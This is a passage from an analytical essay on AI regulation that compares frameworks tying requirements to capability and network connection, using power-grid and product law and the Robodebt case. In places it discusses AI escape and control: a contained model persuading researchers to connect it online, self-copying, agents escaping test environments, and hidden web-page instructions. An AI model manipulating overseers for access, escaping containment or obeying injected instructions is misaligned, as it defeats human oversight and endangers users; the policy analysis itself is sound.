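A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual capability, because no computer is running it. Similarly, a model that has the ability to browse the web cannot use it without an internet connection. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it could find an online calculator and add them, so the task was within its reachable capabilities.

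A developer who tests a model without tools may therefore learn little about what the same model will do with them. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that behavioral tests cannot establish the full list of a model's absolute capabilities, because nobody can try every possible affordance.

Affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, include much more than network connection. They include how many people use the system, the screens, robots and programs that receive its output, and the guardrails that limit it. They also include how the developer trains it. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed collection of data and has almost no effect on the outside world. In online training, it may learn from live conversations with people, so it is in contact with the world before its release. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues consider affordances more important than the usual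 distinction between training and deployment.

Their central recommendation is to audit every proposed change in affordances, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. The amount of auditing should rise with either absolute capabilities or affordances. For example, a company with a model that summarizes documents would need one audit to add web search, another to add email, and a third to open the service to the public. It could publish the weights only after demonstrating that this was safe. The model's training compute would stay the same throughout, so a law with only a compute threshold would treat every version alike.

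The obvious objection to this rule is cost, because users of coding agents connect new tools all the time and auditors could not examine each one. Sharkey and colleagues put safety ahead of cost and political viability, so they don't try to answer this objection. A regulator could make the rule workable by approving classes of change in advance, such as adding tools that only read files, and requiring a new audit only for other changes.

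More fundamentally, capability and affordances don't stay independent. A very capable model is more attractive to thieves and may be better at copying itself to other machines. Theft or self-copying would give it affordances that nobody approved. Sharkey and colleagues therefore expect the two to become correlated in highly capable systems, and urge caution about building such systems at all.

### The person at the screen

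Sharkey and colleagues count monitors "and the people looking at them" among the interfaces that receive a system's output. Suppose a programmer asks an air-gapped model for a script, copies it onto a memory stick and runs it on an office computer. The script will do the same thing there as it would have done if the model had sent it over a cable. The air gap adds a delay and a chance for someone to read the code, but reading it helps only if the reader understands it well enough to spot a problem.

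A person reading a screen can only get information out slowly, which stops some harms but not others. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second. At that speed, it would take more than 1,200 years to read out a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. But 5,000 words of instructions for making a poison would take 20 minutes. An air gap can therefore stop a model's weights from leaving through a human reader, but it does little to contain dangerous knowledge. A memory stick removes the speed limit, so an operator who wants to keep the weights inside has to control what people carry.

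Operators can limit how much information a system sends out by restricting the answers it may give. A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit of information per question, but it is useless for writing songs or software.

The reader can also give the system more access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can communicate only with researchers, through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet. Its contextual capabilities would be small, since it can only produce text at that moment, but its reachable capabilities would include anything it could do online. Two systems at step 1 can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how persuasive they are and who uses the terminal.

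### Deciding which affordances to grant

*The Loss of Control Playbook* uses the idea of affordances to advise policymakers on loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal, but they give three reasons why it cannot yet guide policy.

Experts don't agree on which capabilities a system needs to cause a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice both name deception and self-replication, for example, but only the report lists persuasion and offensive hacking. Researchers also disagree about what the broader capabilities consist of, such as whether a system that survives and adapts on its own must also be able to copy itself. Even with an agreed list, nobody knows how to set the threshold at which each capability becomes dangerous. Stix and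 colleagues add that several capabilities might be dangerous in combination even if each is below its own threshold.

These reasons are persuasive against thresholds for loss of control, but weaker against other thresholds. The knowledge a person needs to make a nerve agent is easier to specify than what a machine needs to escape human control, and companies already test their models for that knowledge. The *Playbook* itself offers its approach as a complement to work on capabilities.

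Under this approach, policymakers examine three factors outside the model that people control: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The deployment context is the setting and the task. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive has a different context from one that helps select targets, although the military uses both. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, some military uses, and AI research itself. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

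Before granting an affordance, a decision-maker should apply three tests:

- Is the affordance necessary for the intended task?
- What actions could it enable, what harm could they do, and how far can permissions limit them?
- Could an advanced system manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances?

Similar tests apply to permissions. The decision-maker should grant only the permissions the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege, and weigh the benefits of each one against the loss of human oversight. For instance, a system allowed to run any code can act without its user knowing.

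An office assistant that schedules meetings, for example, needs to use the calendar and send invitations, so some access to email passes the first test. Full access to the inbox could fail the second, because many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. An assistant that can read the whole inbox and open links could take over its owner's other accounts. The company could avoid this by letting the assistant send invitations to colleagues without reading any mail. Under the third test, the company might also require a technician to approve any wider access, so that the assistant could not get it by asking a busy employee.

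The third test requires measuring capability, because whether a system could manipulate its users depends on how persuasive it is. Decision-makers can use the framework to postpone the argument about capability thresholds, but to apply it properly they will still need capability tests for the strongest models.

Stix and colleagues expect their approach to work now and in the near future, but not indefinitely. Each restriction makes a system less useful, so as systems improve, companies and governments will have more to gain from lifting restrictions, especially if rivals have already done so. Future systems may also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the restrictions by themselves. In the summer of 2026, less than a year after the *Playbook* appeared, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments.

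The *Playbook* predicts that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, such as misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues argue that most paths from this state lead to a loss of control, because avoiding one would require the system to run for its whole service life without a serious fault. This inference is too quick, since a fault in a powerful system may still be minor or easy to contain. The *Playbook* does recommend monitoring, limits on what systems can affect and emergency plans to stop a fault from spreading.

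### How product law defines "connected"

Lawmakers have already defined connection for ordinary products. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies to products whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use involves a "direct or indirect logical or physical data connection" to another device or a network.

Each adjective widens the test. A physical connection can use wires, light, radio waves or a mechanical interface. A logical connection runs through software, as when a browser opens a website. An indirect connection exists when the product is part of a larger system that can itself connect directly. The reason given in the Act for this broad scope is that an attacker can break into a minor product and use it to reach more important ones.

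The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), written by its staff and not an official position, give examples of what the Act covers. It covers an offline text editor because the editor runs on an operating system that can go online. It does not cover a dishwasher that has built-in software but cannot connect to anything, or a toy that only plays recorded sounds.

By this reasoning, the music generator on the offline laptop probably counts as connected. Its maker sells it for ordinary computers, and coverage depends on how people will foreseeably use a product, not on how one owner has set it up. Even an AI server built for a sealed room could be covered if it plugs into a separate workstation, because a connection to a single device is enough. The Act excludes products specifically designed to process classified information, whether or not they are air-gapped.

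An online chatbot may fall outside the Act even though it is far more connected than a text editor. The Act covers products, and the Commission's staff say that a standalone online service is not a product. If the chatbot's maker also sells a phone app that cannot work without the company's servers, the app is a product and the processing on those servers counts as part of it. A model that a company builds only for its own use also falls outside the Act, because the company never puts it on the market.

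Connection determines whether the Act applies to a product, but the product's function, rather than how connected it is, determines how strict the procedure is. Smart door locks and baby monitors face a tougher assessment than most products, and products that essential services depend on face the toughest rules. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had reporting duties since September 11, 2026, and most of the other obligations start on December 11, 2027.

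The United States uses a narrower test for medical devices. The federal statute, as published by GovInfo, defines a "cyber device" as one that includes software validated, installed or authorized by its maker, "has the ability to connect to the internet", and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The government can exempt types of device.

According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, anyone applying to sell a cyber device since March 29, 2023 has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. The maker must also supply updates, list the device's software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

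The American test is whether a device can connect to the internet, so a maker cannot avoid it by shipping a heart monitor with its wireless switched off. Under the European wording, a cable to another device is enough. The American statute is unclear on whether a monitor with only a USB port qualifies, and the FDA invites unsure makers to ask.

Both laws relax requirements for unconnected products, but only the security requirements that arise from a connection. The unconnected dishwasher still has to meet the EU's ordinary product safety rules. Both laws also focus mainly on attackers getting in through the connection. With a capable AI system, the greater concern may be what the system itself sends out, and a device that is well protected against intruders can still let its own software send anything.

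Neither wording would separate AI systems well. Nearly all language models have the ability to connect, because attaching a browser takes little work, and connecting a general-purpose model is also a foreseeable use. A test based on the actual installation could distinguish an isolated copy of a model from one that answers email. But the result would be out of date as soon as somebody added a tool, unless the operator had to report the change first.

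## Frameworks that use capability and connection together

A framework that considers both capability and connection can require anyone who runs a sufficiently capable system to isolate it from outside networks, in addition to meeting every other requirement. It can also reduce the testing, reporting or review required of anyone who runs an isolated system. People easily confuse these two approaches because the same isolation can satisfy the first and qualify for the second. However, only the second lets operators of the most capable systems use isolation to avoid some of the other requirements.

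Two hypothetical systems make the frameworks easier to compare. One is the music generator, now connected to a streaming service where it can publish songs without approval. The other is a superintelligence running on air-gapped computers.

### When capability requires isolation

Williams and Yampolskiy treat isolation as a duty. They score an AI system from 0 to 3 on four scales, where 0 means the system lacks the property.

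| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Turns inputs into outputs by a well-understood process, like GPT-2 | Pursues a goal through repeated interaction with an environment | Acts on its own motivation |
| Goal complexity | Simple optimization | Finds subgoals, and loopholes in how it is scored | Seeks to improve itself and can hide its goals |
| Escape potential | Meets its goal in unexpected and unwanted ways | Tries to hack its environment | Can break through most security, and tries to |
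| Human resemblance | Has a name or a human-looking body | Speaks or moves in ways that support the illusion, like Alexa | Can pass for a human in unrestricted conversation |

If a system scores 2 on any scale, its operator should secure it as if it were a weak human adversary, teach staff about AI hazards and set up an ethics board. If it scores 3 on any scale, or may reach 3, the operator must also air-gap it, impose strict rules on how people interact with it and consult AI safety experts.

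Under these rules, the air-gapped superintelligence's isolation doesn't reduce its operator's other obligations, because the air gap is only one of several requirements. Williams and Yampolskiy also consider it impossible to confine a system at the top of the escape scale indefinitely, though people might get some limited use from it while it is contained.

A single high score triggers all the duties for that level, so one badly chosen test can affect many systems. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy thought a machine able to pass for human in any conversation would probably have to be a general AI. Ordinary chatbots can now do this in text, and the rule would require their operators to air-gap them. A customer-service chatbot would then be unable to talk to the public, which is its job. An air gap would also be a strange way to stop people mistaking a machine for a person, since the operator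 could simply tell them they are talking to a machine.

The level 2 duties also apply too broadly. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection, is rated 2 for goal complexity because it can exploit loopholes in how its solutions are scored. A student who ran one on an offline laptop would therefore need an ethics board.

Williams and Yampolskiy also have rules based on the system's surroundings, and these do require less of systems with limited reach. They consider how much damage someone could do by taking over what the AI controls, how quickly the AI's output takes effect, and whether a person would notice a fault in time. In their view, most research AI needs no complex safeguards because it controls nothing important and only scientists see its output, but a simple program that controls a welding robot needs several layers of protection. They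 also say that any system that could significantly harm bystanders or future generations needs an ethics committee, however simple the AI is.

The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner scores 0 on all four AI scales. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that even an intruder with full control of its movements could do only a few hundred dollars of damage. Because the robot often works unattended and its owner may not understand the path it takes, they suggested warning owners to check the bag when something small goes missing. They also considered a wifi connection with a map and controls advisable. Here the connection is a safety measure because it lets the owner see what the robot is doing. Williams and Yampolskiy later added a note about a robot vacuum that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to free her. This was more harm than they had thought such a machine could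 do, and neither intelligence nor a network connection played a part in it.

Williams and Yampolskiy's analysis of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is closer to the case of the connected music generator. Users manipulated Tay into posting hate speech. Tay had no potential to escape, but they scored it 2 for autonomy and for human resemblance, so it would have needed an ethics board. They also recommended that a person check every post. The same chatbot on an offline laptop would have had the same scores and needed the same board, even though only people in the room could have read its posts.

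### When limited release lowers the requirements

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists different voluntary practices for developers depending on the type of model and how they release it. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. The three types of model are specialized narrow models, such as music generators; advanced narrow and general-purpose models, such as chatbots; and frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art. The four release types are open access to the weights, restricted access through a hosted service, closed development inside an organization, and limited release for research.

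The table compares a specialized model that anyone can download with a frontier model in closed development.

| Practice | Specialized model, open access | Frontier model, closed development |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Match it to the model's low general risk | Comprehensive from the start, with simulated break-ins |
| Planning | No special step | Write down the planned tests and safeguards before research begins |
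| Training | No special step | Start with a small version and test it before scaling up |
| Red-teaming | Part of regular checks for new risks | Repeated throughout development, by staff and outsiders |
| Publication | Ingredients, test results and limitations | No requirement |
| Help for developers who build on the model | Documentation | No requirement |
| Data workers | Pay above the local living wage | The same |
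| Monitoring after release | Optional | No requirement |

The developer of the frontier model has more to do before and during training, while the developer of the specialized model has more to tell the public. That division seems sensible, but the difference within the frontier category is harder to defend. A developer that offers a frontier model through a hosted service has 22 groups of practices to follow, compared with fewer than ten for a developer that keeps the same model inside the company. The shorter list still includes red-teaming by outsiders, but not monitoring, incident reporting or the broader evaluations by outside researchers.

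A model qualifies for the short list by staying unreleased, even if it is not isolated. Partnership on AI says the closed category covers models that companies build directly into products without releasing them. An internal agent that rents computers and edits its successor's training code would qualify for the short list, while the same model answering questions in a public chat window would not.

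Connection does affect the requirements in two other places. One sign of a frontier model is that its developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the world "through released interfaces or applications". Giving a chatbot a browser and a payment card could therefore move it into the highest category with no change to the model, although by this wording, giving the same tools to an unreleased model would not. Partnership on AI also counts connecting a model to live databases that greatly expand its knowledge as a significant update, and encourages the developer to go through the practices again. This is less demanding than the audit Sharkey and colleagues proposed for every new affordance, because it applies only to large changes and the developer carries it out.

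The music generator may not stay in the lowest category. A model belongs in the middle category if people struggle to tell its output from the real thing, even if it has a narrow purpose. A developer who is unsure should choose the higher category. A generator whose songs sound like a human band's would move up whether or not it could publish them.

For open models in this middle category, Partnership on AI divides the duties among the original developer, the people who adapt the model, the websites that host it and the companies that build products with it. It also passes on a suggestion that open models should meet a higher testing standard, because there are fewer ways to correct a mistake after release. For frontier models, it advises developers to begin with restricted access and consider publishing the weights only later.

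### Taking the highest score

Toh and Jain place each system in one of three tiers, which determine who may use it. Anyone can use a Tier 1 system anonymously, and developers can publish its weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only approved organizations can use Tier 3 systems, with a record of everything they do.

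Four axes each suggest a tier: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four suggests:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small model used as a mathematics tutor might score 1 on every axis. The same model would be in Tier 3 if it were used in air traffic control, because aviation is a high-consequence field. Declaring a harmless purpose can't lower a model's tier, so a frontier model stays in Tier 3 even if a company offers it as a school tutor.

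An air gap can't lower a system's tier on the capability axis either, so the isolated superintelligence belongs in Tier 3 if anyone may build it at all. Toh and Jain also want a capability limit, C_max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access controls. The connected music generator might also belong in Tier 3. Its capability is low, but a system that works for long periods with authority over outside actions is high on the autonomy axis, and that alone can raise its tier.

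Toh and Jain also give a formula for how widely people may have access to a system. They let X stand for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The largest permitted value of X is

B(C, A, D, S) = max { X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max }

R is the expected risk, which depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure (D) and the strength of control (K). Control includes checking identities, keeping logs, revoking access and fixing faults. It weakens as X grows, because a developer can't revoke or repair copies that strangers have downloaded. Better evidence of safety (S) strengthens it. The regulator sets the tolerable risk, R_max, and widens access until R reaches R_max.

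Suppose, for illustration, that risk equals a system's potential harm multiplied by X, and that the regulator tolerates a risk of up to 2. For an AI tutor with a potential harm of 2, X can be as high as 1, so anyone may download it. For a frontier model with a potential harm of 20, X can be no higher than 0.1, which might mean offering it only as a hosted service for approved organizations.

The formula shows which way access should move when one of its inputs changes, but a regulator could not use it to calculate a limit. Nobody can measure R for a frontier model, and a breadth of 0.1 has no agreed meaning. S also mixes declared use, which can raise a system's tier, with evidence of safety, which widens access within the tier as it improves.

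The formula also accounts for who can use a system but not for what the system can reach. An approved organization could give a Tier 3 agent a bank account and a cloud server without changing X. The autonomy axis partly covers this, since the agent would then act on outside systems, but an inspector would have to notice the new tools.

Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers. They admit that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights regardless.

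### Letting capability limit permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ratings that engineers at ExxonMobil use for the company's own agents. The capability rating, from C1 to C5, covers what an agent can do, and the permission rating, from A1 to A5, covers what the company lets it do. An agent's capability rating sets the highest permission rating it can have.

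| Capability | Highest permission |
|---|---|
| C1: gives results when someone calls it | A1: does single tasks at a person's command |
| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2: recommends, and people carry out the work |
| C3: plans and uses tools on a task that a person defines | A3: acts under supervision, with ways to undo or limit mistakes |
| C4: turns a goal into an open-ended series of tasks | A4: acts within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
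| C5: runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | A5: makes decisions under policies that people set in advance |

A reviewer starts with the capability rating and asks whether the risk would be acceptable at a permission level the rating allows. If not, the reviewer tries a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application instead of using it.

One of the company's systems looks for gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out their causes and starts jobs to fill them. Each of its component agents rates only C3, but together they can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a complete plan, so the whole system rates C4. Testing agents one at a time can therefore understate what they can do together. The company runs the system at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data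 that depends on it. Zheng and colleagues justify letting the system act at all partly because the repairs are reversible. But somebody has to notice the damage before reversing it, and they acknowledge that a bad job can lower data quality silently.

Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 written reports a year from oil and gas fields. It is rated C3 but restricted to A2, which allows it only to advise. A wrong decision about equipment can be impossible to undo once the equipment is down a well, and there is often no independent record for checking the system's conclusion. These two cases show that a company can restrict an agent without understating its capability. They don't establish that the restrictions reduce accidents, because there is no comparison with agents the company managed differently.

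The connected music generator would probably rate C1, since it produces songs on request. The company could then give it no more than A1, and a person would have to publish each song. The limit is presumably there because a system that can't plan or notice its own mistakes should not work alone.

The worry about the superintelligence is that it may be too competent. It would rate C5, which allows any permission level up to A5, so its capability rating would not restrict it. A reviewer could restrict it only by judging the risk unacceptable. Zheng and colleagues leave that judgment to an organization's existing risk assessment, which may be enough for an ordinary business tool. A regulator worried about catastrophe would need another rule that lowers a system's maximum permission level if it has certain capabilities.

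### Adding duties for each connection

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework bases its list of duties on what an agent can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee, who work at the government's technology agency and a Singapore university, describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025). The framework lists 13 capabilities, including planning, writing documents, running code and changing system settings. It also counts internet access, business transactions and control of a computer as capabilities, though most other writers would call these affordances.

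Every agent has some risks from its language model, instructions, tools and memory. Each capability adds further risks, and each risk comes with recommended safeguards. An organization rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and sets its own minimum score for action. For example, an agent that can search the web may read a page containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Khoo and colleagues rate this risk 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. They suggest filtering web content before the model reads it, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages.

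The framework is applied to two invented agents. Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, has three capabilities. Vibe Coder, which builds simple web applications for people who can't program, has seven.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Risks to assess | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood for action | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Risks that need action | 10 | 25 |

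Vibe Coder has two and a half times as many risks that need action, but its capabilities account for only part of the difference. Khoo and colleagues point out that its imaginary owner is also more cautious and acts on less likely risks.

The number of risks to assess is a better guide. Khoo and colleagues say that Vibe Coder has twice as many risks arising from capabilities as Researcher. If that is exact, and both agents share the same basic risks, Vibe Coder's 10 extra risks equal the number that Researcher's capabilities create. The other 28 of Researcher's 38 risks then come from the parts and design that every agent has. Cutting Researcher off from the internet would remove some of the 10 and leave the 28. Under this framework, an isolated agent can therefore omit only the safeguards that the missing connection would have made necessary.

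The framework works less well for the superintelligence because it mainly records what a system can do, not how well. An air-gapped superintelligence that plans, writes and runs code would have a shorter list of risks than Vibe Coder, which does the same things worse but can also search the web. An organization could correct this by giving the superintelligence much higher ratings for impact and likelihood, but it couldn't learn from the list of capabilities that it needed to.

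Adding up risks one capability at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can both read private files and send email can send the files to a stranger, a risk that neither capability creates alone. Khoo and colleagues ask organizations to look for such combinations among the risks that remain after applying the safeguards.

### Impact and connection on the power grid

The operators of North America's power grid already follow security rules that consider both a system's impact and its connectivity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these mandatory standards for the computers that run the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Operators classify each system as high, medium or low impact, based on what it does and how much risk it could pose to the grid. They also determine how it is connected.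 A draft of NERC's *CIP-006-7* (2021) describes the purpose as matching requirements to "impact and connectivity characteristics".

Some of the duties arise directly from a network connection. NERC's *CIP-005-8* requires operators to put an electronic security perimeter around high- and medium-impact systems on a network that uses a routable protocol, which lets data travel between networks. A newer standard covers monitoring inside that perimeter. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that its requirements depend on whether a computer outside the perimeter can reach the system through a two-way routable connection.

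| Impact | No outside connection | Outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| High | Monitoring required | Monitoring required |
| Medium | No requirement | Monitoring required |
| Low | No requirement | No requirement |

Isolation therefore reduces the requirements for medium-impact systems but not for high-impact ones. FERC wanted the monitoring because earlier standards concentrated on keeping intruders out. A supplier or employee with authorized access could still introduce a threat, which could then spread between devices undetected. This can happen on a network with no outside connection, so it makes sense to monitor the most important systems whether or not they are connected.

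There is no evidence yet on how well this rule works. Black & Veatch's *CIP-015 compliance guide* says compliance begins in 2028, with 36 months allowed for high-impact sites and 60 for medium-impact ones. FERC has already found a gap and told NERC to extend the monitoring to systems that control access from outside the perimeter, since an attacker who takes over one of them can enter as a trusted user. NERC's draft of the next version, *Project 2025-02 Technical Rationale* (2025), keeps traffic to and from low-impact systems out of scope.

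FERC (2026) approved new protections for low-impact systems under another standard, including checks on the identity of people who connect remotely, because an attacker might take over many small systems at once and do damage that none of them could do alone. This problem is worse for AI systems, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. A regulator who assessed each copy separately could put all of them in the lowest tier.

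The comparison with AI has limits. Impact measures the importance of what a computer controls, so it is closer to Toh and Jain's field of use than to capability. The standards also deal mainly with attackers getting in, and their definition of an outside connection requires traffic in both directions, so a cable that only sends data out would not count. That may be reasonable for a substation computer, which won't send its own software to another machine, but a capable AI system might, and an outgoing cable could then be its most dangerous connection.

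### Three scoring rules compared

To rank all AI systems by how strict their requirements should be, a regulator would need a rule for combining the capability and connection scales. As an illustration that isn't part of any framework, suppose capability scores 1 for a narrow tool, 2 for a general system of roughly human skill and 3 for a superintelligence. Connection scores 1 for an isolated system, 2 for one with filtered access and 3 for one with open access. The regulator could take the higher of the two scores, multiply them, or use the capability score as the tier and add one for open access.

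| System | Capability | Connection | Higher score | Product | Capability, plus 1 if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline music generator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Music generator that publishes online | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| General assistant with filtered access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General agent with open access | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Isolated superintelligence | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Superintelligence with open access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

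Taking the higher score gives the connected music generator the same score as the isolated superintelligence. This is right only if open access alone justifies the strictest duties, which is hard to believe for a program that can only write songs. The superintelligence also scores 3 with or without internet access, so its operator could connect it without facing any new requirement, even though that is probably the change a regulator would most want to catch.

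Multiplying the scores also gives those two systems the same overall score. The method resembles calculating expected harm by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability, but the scores are only ranks. A 3 doesn't mean three times as much capability or connection as a 1. The general assistant with filtered access scores 4, so it would face stricter requirements than the isolated superintelligence, which scores 3. If the regulator had scored capability as 1, 10 and 100 instead, the order would reverse, with the assistant at 20 and the superintelligence at 100, although neither system had changed.

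With multiplication, isolation also lowers the most capable system's score the most. Isolating the superintelligence lowers its score by 6 points, from 9 to 3, while isolating the music generator lowers its score by only 2. A regulator who accepts this must assume that an air gap works about as well on a superintelligence as on a music generator.

If capability sets the tier and open access adds one, the connected music generator gets 2 and the isolated superintelligence gets 3. A regulator who uses this rule assumes that isolation should never lower the requirements below the tier set by capability. The rule also makes open access equivalent to one full step of capability, for which there is no particular reason. The general agent with open access now ties with the isolated superintelligence, and some people would find this tie no better than the one it replaced. The rule also doesn't account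 for what a system is connected to. A narrow program that controls a water plant's pumps over the open internet would get the same 2 as the music generator, unless the regulator added a separate score for the field of use, as Toh and Jain do.

With a table like the power grid's, the regulator sets requirements for each of the nine combinations separately instead of calculating them. The regulator can then relax requirements for isolated systems in the middle of the capability scale but not at the top. This takes more work, but it lets people challenge each choice separately. For example, someone who thinks an isolated general system needs outside testing can object to that entry without changing the rest.

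Even a good ranking doesn't determine which duties belong at each level. The operator of the connected music generator needs a login with limited permissions and a quick way to take songs down. The operator of the isolated superintelligence needs protection against theft of the weights, independent review and strict rules for the people who read its output. If both systems score 3 and face the same duties, each operator will have to meet some that serve no purpose. A regulator could instead base some duties on capability, some on connection and a few on both, such as requiring approval before anyone connects a highly capable system to an outside network.

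## Should capability decide the requirements?

Most of the schemes described so far give capability more weight than any other fact about a system. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The worst harm a system can do grows with its capability.
2. Requirements are costly, so they should be proportionate to the harm they might prevent.
3. Regulators can learn how capable a system is before it does harm.
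4. Capability predicts harm better than the available alternatives do.

If all four are true, developers of more capable systems should face stricter requirements. The word "worst" matters because a rule designed around the worst case may fail to address harm that happens far more often.

### The worst a system can do

A system can't do harm that is beyond its abilities. If two systems have the same access to the world, and one can do everything the other can and more, the worst harm the more capable one can do is at least as bad. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list dangers that may soon set the most advanced systems apart, including large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a tendency to deceive their own developers. In *ARC*, a company's proposal for governing robots, Eide and Holt (2026) similarly argue that a remotely operated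 robot does harm only when its operator does, whereas a highly autonomous one can do harm at scale before anyone can step in.

But simple systems can do grave harm too. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court judgment, explains that the system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person seemed to have earned more than they reported, the government could claim a debt.

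Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Anyone with a pocket calculator could divide A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights, get A$1,000 for each, and wrongly conclude that she hid A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. People told the court of financial hardship, severe anxiety and suicides. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt he did not owe.

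A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials had warning before the scheme began. In 2014, the department that designed it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, and a government lawyer advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. In 2021 the judge had seen little evidence that those in charge knew the scheme was unlawful, but the commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis.

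Officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt removed those checks and used averaging much more often. By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The minister quotes the commission's estimate that the scheme had a net cost of about A$565 million in a Department of Social Services transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The cost has since grown, because the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

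Supporters of capability tiers can accept that Robodebt shows a weak system can do serious harm, because their premise is about how much worse a strong one could be. The sum wrongly claimed under Robodebt was less than a hundredth of the financial damage in Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe. Supporters can also blame the people in charge. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, said that people had misjudged the machine's limits and that the machine itself had not failed.

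That reply defends the premise but narrows it. More capability might even have reduced harm like Robodebt's, since a better system could have detected irregular earnings and requested payslips. The worst possible harm may grow with capability while everyday harm does not, so the premise supports extra duties to prevent catastrophe but doesn't justify exempting weak systems from other duties.

### Duties that should stay the same

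The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended three duties for automated decisions in government services, none of which depends on how advanced the system is. People affected should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should say on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works. They should make the rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

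It seems right that requirements for explanation, appeal and fairness should not depend on a system's capability. A person who loses a month's rent deserves a reason and a chance to object because of what they stand to lose, and the loss is the same whether a formula or a frontier model got the sum wrong. Similarly, an employer who unfairly rejects older applicants wrongs them equally whether it uses a spreadsheet or a neural network.

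However, these duties apply only when somebody uses a system to make decisions about people. A music generator makes no such decisions, so there is nothing to appeal. A system's capability is not enough to tell whether it is used this way.

An explanation might have exposed Robodebt early, since any casual worker could have seen what was wrong with averaging. A right of appeal was not enough, because the commission found that neither the appeals tribunal nor the ombudsman had really hindered the scheme. It therefore also suggested a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

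The duty stays the same, but how hard it is to meet depends on the system. An agency can publish the averaging rule in a sentence, but nobody can yet do that for a language model with a trillion weights.

### Costs and thresholds

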